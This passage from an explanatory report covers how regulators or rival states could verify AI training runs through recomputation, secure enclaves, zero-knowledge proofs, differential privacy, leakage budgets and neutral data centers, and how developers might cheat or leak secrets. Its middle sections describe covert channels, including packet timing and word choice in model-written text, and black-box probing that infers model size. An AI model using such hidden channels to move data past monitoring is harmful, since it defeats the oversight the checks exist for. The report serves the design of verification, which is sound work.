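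The conversion fails for mixture-of-experts models, whose FLOP total reflects only the active weights. A rival would also have to guess how far the developer's ratio of tokens to weights differs from Meta's.

### What customers can infer without an inspection

Anyone who can use the model can get part of this information. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses classical literature and religious texts, which are in nearly every large training set. A model with more weights can memorize more of them, so Nikolić submits fragments of these texts, records how often the model predicts the next word correctly, and calculates a cautious lower bound on its size. The same measurements can show which of two models is larger.

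Other methods estimate the model's structure. A model computes its scores for all possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and earlier researchers showed that enough of these scores reveal the length of that list, called the model's width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) also uses response times, which grow with the number of layers and the length of the text. For models with at least 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, provided the width estimate was accurate. An error that large would put the model in the example at 190 or 620 billion weights, which is no more precise than the estimate from the two FLOP thresholds.

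A developer that sells access to its model therefore can't keep the size entirely secret, and an inspection that reveals a rough size does little extra harm. But if a developer proved its model's exact loss on well-known books, the inspector would get much the same signal that Nikolić uses, without the limits a company can put on its customers. That is a reason to reveal only whether the loss fell within the permitted range.

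### Limiting the leak

The simplest protection is to make the inspector fix all the questions before any are answered. Ten thresholds named in advance divide the candidates into only 11 groups, compared with 1,024 when each question can depend on the previous answer. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes how to calculate an adaptive questioner's best strategy by working backwards from the last question. Before agreeing to a series of checks, a developer could use this calculation to find the most they could reveal.

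A fixed list doesn't help if the questions are badly chosen. Ten questions such as "is the third binary digit of the learning rate a 1?" identify one of 1,024 settings, even if the inspector names all ten questions beforehand. The developer should therefore refuse questions that have no bearing on the agreed rules. A fixed list also prevents the inspector from following up on an unexpected result.

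A query budget limits the total information an inspector can get from its checks. With 20 verdicts per training run, the inspector can learn at most 20 bits, whatever questions it asks. Everyone who might share answers has to draw on the same budget, and checks that end without a verdict have to count against it. Hardware faults complicate this because the inspector needs more verdicts to clear up a mismatch caused by an innocent error, and a developer with something to hide could provoke such errors until the budget ran out. The two sides could set aside some verdicts for disputes, but that would raise the limit on what the inspector can learn.

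A program can hide its running time by always answering after a fixed delay longer than the slowest honest run. The text search in the example takes about seven hours, so a 12-hour delay would leave the server idle for about five. Alternatively, the program can round its finishing time up to one of four agreed times, so its timing reveals at most two bits per run. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) calculates limits on how much repeated timings reveal about a secret key when a system disguises each input with a random number before processing it. Nobody has published such limits for programs that check a training run.

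The developer can hide the size of a checkpoint by extending its Merkle tree to 30 levels, with random values in place of the empty branches, which adds 320 bytes to each path. The neutral data center would then have to choose the blocks, because an inspector who chose them at random could estimate the size from how many requests landed on padding. Padding the calculation itself adds more overhead, since making a check of 405 billion weights take as long as a check of a trillion would require about 2.5 times the work.

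The developer can also release information late or on a fixed schedule. It could send one hash-chain entry every two hours, whatever the batch size, and continue with dummy entries after the run ends. The inspector would no longer see when the batch size changed or the cluster failed. A delay releases the same number of bits but makes them less useful to a rival. It also makes them less useful as a warning, because a 67-day run could be over before a quarterly verdict arrived.

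Both sides need to confirm that nothing else travels with the permitted message. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues lets them do this without either side having to trust a processor built by the other. It sits between a data center and the outside world and sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic. The hashes pass through an optical splitter, which gives the developer a copy, and then through a developer-controlled device that sends them out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. The inspector can check that this device hasn't altered the hashes.

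Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly to stop a developer from secretly sending results out of the data center, but their figures also show how much a rigged machine could leak. On a 100-gigabit link, a sender that varied the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could leak up to 19 bits per window. At that rate, it would take more than 100 years to send the weights in the example but about 70 minutes to send a one-megabyte training program. A sender could leak much more by reordering the packets.

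Cankaya and colleagues estimate that text written by a model is an even larger channel, because small differences in rounding let a sender choose some of the words. If a checker repeats the calculation with the same random numbers, the channel's capacity falls from as much as 17 bits per token to about 0.1. An inspector who read a million tokens of answers would then receive at most about 100,000 hidden bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is still enough to hold a learning rate schedule. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway and say it still needs testing.

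### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy limits leakage by adding random noise to answers. The two sides choose a number ε (epsilon) and decide which secrets the inspector shouldn't be able to tell apart. No answer may then be more than e^ε times as likely under one of these secrets as under another, so a smaller ε gives more protection.

For a yes-or-no answer, the program tells the truth with probability

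e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. With ε = 1, this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. Ten noisy answers about the binary digits of a secret with 1,024 possible values would all be true only 4.4% of the time, whereas ten exact answers would identify it with certainty.

However, an innocent developer fails 27% of the time. If an inspector initially thinks cheating and honesty are equally likely, a "fail" raises the estimated chance of cheating to only 73%. The inspector can become more certain by asking again with fresh noise and taking the majority answer, but each answer adds its ε to the total privacy loss.

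| Answers with ε = 1 | Chance that the majority is right | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 82% | 3 |
| 11 | 95% | 11 |
| 23 | 99% | 23 |

A single answer with ε = 2.9 would also be right 95% of the time, so asking 11 times uses nearly four times as much of the budget for the same certainty. Parties who need a reliable verdict should therefore agree on one answer with less noise. The program should also store that answer and repeat it whenever the inspector asks the same question.

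Neither side may control the noise, because a developer who did could turn a fail into a pass. The two sides can generate it together, as they do when drawing training segments. A developer who fails the check could still blame the noise, and nobody could rule that out without seeing the exact answer.

Noise works better on counts. In the virology check on 10,000 sampled passages, the program can hide whether any single passage was about virology, with ε = 1, by adding a random number typically about one in size, which hardly affects a count near the limit of 83. But hiding whether the developer used a source that supplied 1,000 of the passages would require noise of about 1,000, which would make the count useless. Differential privacy can therefore protect one person's emails or a single document, but not the data mixture, which matters more to the developer.

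### Leakage that nobody has measured

No one has published a real training inspection, so there is no published measurement of what one gives away. In the closest test so far, Trask and colleagues ran a finished model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The test ran inside an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, and only aggregate results left the enclave. Trask and colleagues state that the protection holds as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't work together against a user. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not helping Google.

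Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for attackers to test proposed systems, and Smith's measure could be used to score such a test. In each trial, the organizers could give a mock developer one of 1,024 training schedules at random and carry out the entire inspection. Attackers would see everything an inspector sees, including delays and failed attempts, and make one guess at the schedule. If they were right in 5% of trials instead of the 0.1% expected by chance, the inspection would have leaked at least 5.7 bits, and better attackers might extract more. A few hundred trials with small models would be affordable, but they wouldn't show what an inspector could learn from two months of failures and pauses on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs.

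## Choosing and carrying out an inspection

No single method covers all three claims in the running example, so an inspector has to combine several. The choice usually depends first on what the parties are willing to trust, and then on cost.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the inspector must trust | Best measured overhead and its scale | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
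| Recomputation | The recorded steps lead to the recorded weights | Whoever runs and guards the neutral data center | The machines in that data center | 1.6% to make training repeatable, with 7 billion weights on eight H100s (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Pilot under construction; no neutral site between rivals |
| Secure enclave | An agreed program reached this verdict on the committed data | The chip maker | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | Under 1% for answering questions with 72 billion weights; 11–13% for training with about 40 billion (Asad and Grunseid) | On sale, but weak against physical attack |
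| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights gave an answer, or committed data gave the weights | The mathematics and the proving software | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 times the normal work for an answer from a 400-billion-weight model (FlashProve); 15 minutes per training update with 10 million weights (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Prototype for model identity; research for training |
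| Joint computation | A result calculated from both sides' secrets | The protocol and its own computers | The protocol and its own computers | Thousands of times the normal work, with 110 million weights (Huang and colleagues) | Usable for totals and lists, not for large models |
| Statistical tests | Declared data left traces in the weights | Whoever runs the place where the tests read the weights | The same place, and that nobody trained the model to fool the tests | None measured at scale; 1.3% estimated, after tests on up to 1 billion weights (Choi and colleagues) | Research |

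The overhead figures measure different things. The 1.6% covers making a developer's training run repeatable, but not the repeats themselves. A text search or a classifier needs its own row only because someone has to run it, usually in an enclave or a neutral data center.

### Covering every way to cheat

Baker and colleagues break an inspection into four questions:

1. Did the developer do the work it declared?
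2. Does that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
4. Does anyone have large data centers they haven't declared?

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the one with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose the checks on the first three questions catch a violation 95%, 97% and 80% of the time, but the search for hidden data centers succeeds only 30% of the time. The whole inspection then has about a 30% chance of catching a cheater, and repeating more training segments won't improve it. Adding an independent source that finds hidden data centers half the time would raise the chance to 65%. Baker and colleagues warn that this rule of thumb doesn't account for a developer who combines small violations under each question.

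Their six layers are a way to get such independent sources. Each layer is a family of similar tools that could answer all four questions on its own:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. An enclave's signed report and a log kept by the same chip both depend on the chip maker, so someone who has broken the chip's security may defeat both.

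Some rules need fewer checks. A limit on how many chips a country owns requires only the search for undeclared data centers. A rule that a developer must do something, such as serve the model it claims to serve, requires only a check that the declared work happened. The identity claim in the example is of this kind, so it is the easiest of the three to verify. The other two require much more evidence because they are about things the developer did not do.

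### An inspection by a domestic regulator

A domestic regulator can rely on enclaves for much of an inspection, because it usually trusts the same chip makers as the company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, thinks chips such as the H100 already allow credible checks on low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale, but that checks on extremely sensitive ones will require serious investment in data-center security. A regulator can reduce the risk of physical tampering by renting machines from a cloud company that doesn't compete with the developer, so that the developer never has physical access to them.

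To check the size of the run, the regulator collects the hash-chain entries during training. Afterwards, an agreed program reads the record in an enclave, calculates the total and reports only whether it is below 10^26 FLOP. Staff then repeat 300 randomly chosen updates on a rented, disconnected cluster to check the record, since the total can't be trusted if the record is false. They can't rely on enclaves for the repeats because nobody has shown that protected GPUs work efficiently across many servers.

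The rest of the developer's cluster has 20 million spare GPU-hours, which at peak speed could push the total about 0.8×10^25 FLOP over the limit. If the regulator can account for 2.3 million of those hours, about one in nine, using billing records and rerun customer requests, the remainder is too small to break the limit. The timing of the rerun updates also gives a rough check on the developer's claim that its chips reached only 41% of peak speed.

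Evaluators run their tests in an enclave on a server with eight B200s, which has enough memory for the 810 GB of weights. To confirm the model's identity before the tests begin, the program hashes the weights and compares the result with the last entry in the training record. An enclave suits this job better than FlashProve, which doesn't support dense models and would show the developer the questions. Enclaves may not work for much larger models. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current ones as generally unsuitable for models with several terabytes of weights.

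The regulator can publish the exclusion list because it contains only books, so private matching is unnecessary. A program searches the text in an enclave. The 300 repeated updates that support the size claim also show that the developer trained on the batches the program searched, at least for about 99% of the run.

That last 1% matters because the listed books would fit into seven updates. Baker and colleagues leave such cases outside their scope. They consider a rule covering 90% of a model's training data verifiable, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it, because breaking the latter takes only a small amount of computing. Whistleblowers may not help much either if only a few engineers knew. The regulator should therefore certify only that the committed batches contain none of the listed books and that at least 99% of the updates used those batches. For the remainder, it has to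 rely on the developer's signed statement and the penalty for lying.

### The same inspection between two rival states

Neither state will accept an enclave if the other's companies control its keys, so the secret work moves to a neutral data center. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting state supply, secure and operate the machines inside, while the developer's state controls everything around them. The developer's state has guards who check what people carry out, block radio signals and limit how much data leaves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which each state brings its own computers and the results are compared, so that neither has to trust the other's machines.

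Researchers have made different types of chip produce identical results only on small models, so to repeat a large run exactly, the inspecting state would probably have to use the same type of chip as the developer. This is awkward because the developer's country may have made that chip. The inspecting state could buy the chips itself from ordinary stock. It could also recalculate a random sample of single operations on a simple processor of its own, which is practical even if repeating a whole update isn't.

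To check the size of the run, the two states still use the hash chain and the 300 repeats, but they add devices on the network cables to collect evidence the developer doesn't control. Billing records can't reliably account for the spare GPU-hours, because a state can order a company to falsify them. Instead, the developer could divide its spare GPUs into the small, slowly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest, which can't be faked with false records.

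Sensors offer another check. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings could expose a state that was disguising its work. *Summary* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a classifier that recognizes training from hardware measurements such as memory use and power, and a way to build classifiers that detect disguised training. A classifier is still a weak basis for an accusation, since the other state can study it and adapt, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

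The zero-knowledge protocol makes the exact total public, so the states should not use it for this claim, even if it becomes available, unless its designers change that. Staff at the neutral site can instead report only whether the total is under the limit. Neither approach finds a hidden data center, so each state will still depend on its intelligence services and a register of chips.

**The identity of the model.** The inspecting state brings its test questions to the neutral site. Machines there check the weights against the record, run the tests and release a pass or fail, without letting the developer's state read the questions or the inspecting state take away the answers. A zero-knowledge proof would be a good choice for later tests of a mixture-of-experts model, because the weights would no longer have to travel. Joint computation makes sense only for a few questions that are too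 secret to bring to the site.

The exclusion list may contain classified weapons documents. Private matching lets each state keep its own list at home, but it misses paraphrases. A state that worries about paraphrases would have to bring its documents to the neutral site for a fuller search.

If the inspection finds a violation, the states still have to decide whether the company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments and cloud providers responsible for reporting violations on their territory or machines. A government that reports a company promptly is probably not behind the violation, while one that stays silent may be.

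All of this is still a plan. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of the design that uses computers from both sides, relays a reminder from the designer, Naci Cankaya, that the design is a proposal and many of its pieces need extensive work.

### Who writes the program

In domestic inspections, the regulator or an auditor would normally write the program and the developer would review it. For inspections between two states, War on the Rocks proposes a technical secretariat that both govern. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) when something looked wrong. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organization should carry out inspections.

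Both sides need a veto over the program, since a flaw in it could harm either one. But a developer could then block an inspection by rejecting every version. One solution is to set a deadline and keep using the last approved version until both sides accept a new one. Approving a program before anyone needs it also stops the developer from tailoring its objections to a run it has already done.

Mistakes will still get through. Suppose a developer fails the text search, and the two sides discover that the program used fingerprints too short to avoid accidental matches. Fixing the program changes its hash, so both sides have to approve it again. They can then run the new version on the same committed batches if the developer kept them, which takes only 62 TB of storage. In the forum version of Cankaya's proposal, the developer stores the original evidence for as long as the inspector may challenge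 it.

Repairing a check after a developer fails it looks like making an excuse. The two sides should test the old and new versions of the check on made-up data that both helped prepare. They should apply the new version to runs that passed earlier as well as the one that failed, because a flaw that wrongly failed one developer may have wrongly cleared another.

### When a check fails

An inspector who finds something suspicious but inconclusive has options short of an accusation. Baker and colleagues list them in order of severity:

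1. Ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity more intensively, for instance by repeating more of the run.
3. Use more intrusive checks, such as letting a program release more than a yes or no, or eventually letting inspectors read code.
4. Demand a pause in some or all of the developer's computing.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a developer can't get away with a series of ambiguous violations.

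Each step costs the developer more than the last. At $2 per GPU-hour, pausing the 16,384 GPUs in the example would cost about $790,000 a day, not counting the cost of the delay. This gives an honest developer a reason to keep good records, but it also gives a rival a reason to raise false suspicions. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows. They also need a rule for refusals to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses, and AI inspectors could do the same.

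The limit for failure is hard to set because estimates of how often hardware faults occur differ widely. Baker and colleagues call them very rare, citing studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, which would mean about one in the example run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates that cover wrong results more broadly and imply 260 to 2,600 silent errors in that run. The interruptions that Meta traced to silent corruption averaged one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but this rate excludes errors that nobody noticed, since they wouldn't have interrupted anything.

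At the higher fault rates, an inspector who treated any mismatch as cheating would often accuse an honest developer. One update takes about 27 GPU-hours, so an honest developer would have at least one mismatch in 300 repeated updates between 8% and 56% of the time, depending on the fault rate. The parties can instead repeat 1,000 updates and fail the developer only if seven or more don't match. Even at the highest fault rate, an honest developer would then fail about 2% of the time, while one that falsified 1% of its updates would fail about 97% of the time. The repeats would take about 27 hours on 1,000 H100s.

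These odds apply only if the developer still has the weights from which each chosen update started. If it has to recreate them from an older checkpoint, a fault anywhere in between prevents a match, so saving checkpoints frequently makes an honest developer less likely to fail the inspection.

Mismatches can also help inspectors tell hardware faults from cheating. Inspectors can find the mismatched update with Verde's dispute procedure or the similar binary search that Srivastava and colleagues use, then trace the mismatch to a single operation with Verde's procedure. A faulty chip usually gets one operation wrong, and the rest of the update follows correctly from that wrong result. If the developer trained on a different batch, almost everything in the update is wrong from the start. Faults should also recur on the same few chips and not cluster around particular data. A careful cheater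 could imitate a fault in a single operation, so inspectors should count such cases even when each one looks like an accident.

### Who may ask for a repeat

An honest developer may want a repeat inspection to clear its name, and an inspector may want one to settle a doubt. But a developer could abuse this right by requesting repeats until it passed by chance, and an inspector could abuse it by using each round to gather more information.

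The two sides can limit this by letting the inspector repeat only the same question, with the same program and freshly drawn updates, and by adding the new results to the old ones instead of replacing them. Every repeat should also count against the agreed limit on how much the inspector can learn. An inspector who wants to ask a different question would first have to show the joint commission some evidence.

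Requesting a special inspection is politically difficult because it amounts to an accusation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no state has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure, which allows members to demand an inspection of another member. A treaty on AI could avoid some of this difficulty by scheduling a few extra rounds at random every year for each side. A state that suspected something could then wait for the next round or use one of its own limited requests, as the Soviet Union and the United States would have done if they had agreed in 1963 on how many inspections to allow.

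### How soon could this work?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who question employees and examine equipment by hand could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the technical methods need years of research, but concluded that governments with the political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. They expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well.

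Baker and colleagues are more cautious about relying on people for information. They agree that interviews and whistleblower programs need little preparation, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. They also do not expect current chips to be secure enough against a state, and cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security technologies. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see promise in separate devices that engineers can attach to existing chips.

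Sources disagree most about how long new hardware and new mathematics will take. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that their zero-knowledge protocol could reach a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, by mid-2029. They estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install, and they expect open designs to take longer because countries would have to agree on them. Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years for one version of FlexHEG, but that covers only design and testing, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

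The 36-month estimate deserves some scepticism. It depends on progress on several fronts at once, and one of those, a proof of the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic, could force a redesign. The estimate also means little until someone has funded all three years, and the work is small so far. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a co-author asks for about $8,000 a month, for four to twelve months, to design and test the protocols while others build prototypes.

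There is more agreement on what to do first. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports on a May 2026 meeting at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without full access to them. The non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organized the meeting. Participants thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running, and they saw commercial uses for such proofs. They treated evidence about training as a direction for future research. Anthropic released FlashProve less than six months later, which supports their judgement about running models. In the forum discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reply similarly recommends starting with checks on running models and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

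That order suits a domestic regulator, which could begin with identity tests in rented enclaves and add hash chains to the next large training run. It suits rival states less well, because an audit of a finished model can't reveal how much computing produced it. Their main obstacle is setting up a neutral data center, and much of that work is construction and negotiation that doesn't have to wait for better cryptography.

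Work to build this field began only recently. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people tried to agree on what to build. Participants at the AViD workshop also asked for designs that don't require replacing or modifying data-center hardware, which would remove the longest delays from every timetable above.

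### Does more checking create more suspicion?

War on the Rocks argues that better technology may not make an agreement easier. Each additional check may reveal something valuable, such as how quickly a country can mobilize its chips or which sites do military work. Limiting what a check reveals leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand more checks. Better AI analysis doesn't break this cycle, because it helps inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data.

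The article compares AI with two older cases from research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, so states could monitor them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. A training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter, it can do permitted and forbidden work in the same building.

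An inspector checking a declared run can get much more assurance with almost no loss of secrecy. Repeating 3,000 updates instead of 300 takes more computing time, but the neutral data center still releases one word. Physical measurements can also protect secrets, in their case by collecting less information. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that sensors give only a coarse picture of what a data center is doing, which may be an advantage when states are most worried about leaks.

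This reply doesn't work for undeclared runs. To become more confident that a rival has no hidden data center, a state has to learn more about the rival's chips, power supply and staff, and no verdict-only program can do that for it. Baker and colleagues' list of responses to ambiguous findings has the same problem, since several of the steps give the inspector more access. They propose limiting inspections to very large amounts of computing, which would exclude most of a country's activity. This reduces what the inspector sees, but it won't satisfy a state that fears smaller violations.

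War on the Rocks suggests a less demanding agreement, such as one to declare every training run above a certain size. Each side would get warning of what the other is doing, with no cap on how far either may go. A missed violation would then do less harm, and governments might tolerate more uncertainty. They would still have to choose how much, as they did in 1963, when neither of the numbers discussed, three and seven inspections a year, came from a technical calculation. The article adds that such an agreement works only if neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expects its lead to become permanent gains little from mutual warning, however well the checks protect its secrets.
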